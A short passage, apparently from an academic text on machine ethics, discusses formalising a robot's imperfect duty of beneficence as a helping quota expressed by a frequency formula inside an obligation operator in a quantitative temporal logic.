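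A quota preserves such a remaining duty however badly the robot chose before, because each refusal raises the share of the remaining opportunities that it must take. One could state that the robot ought to maintain a given rate by placing a frequency formula such as G^0.3 help inside an obligation operator. No published work seems to have done this for beneficence, or to have stated the duty in any other quantitative temporal logic.
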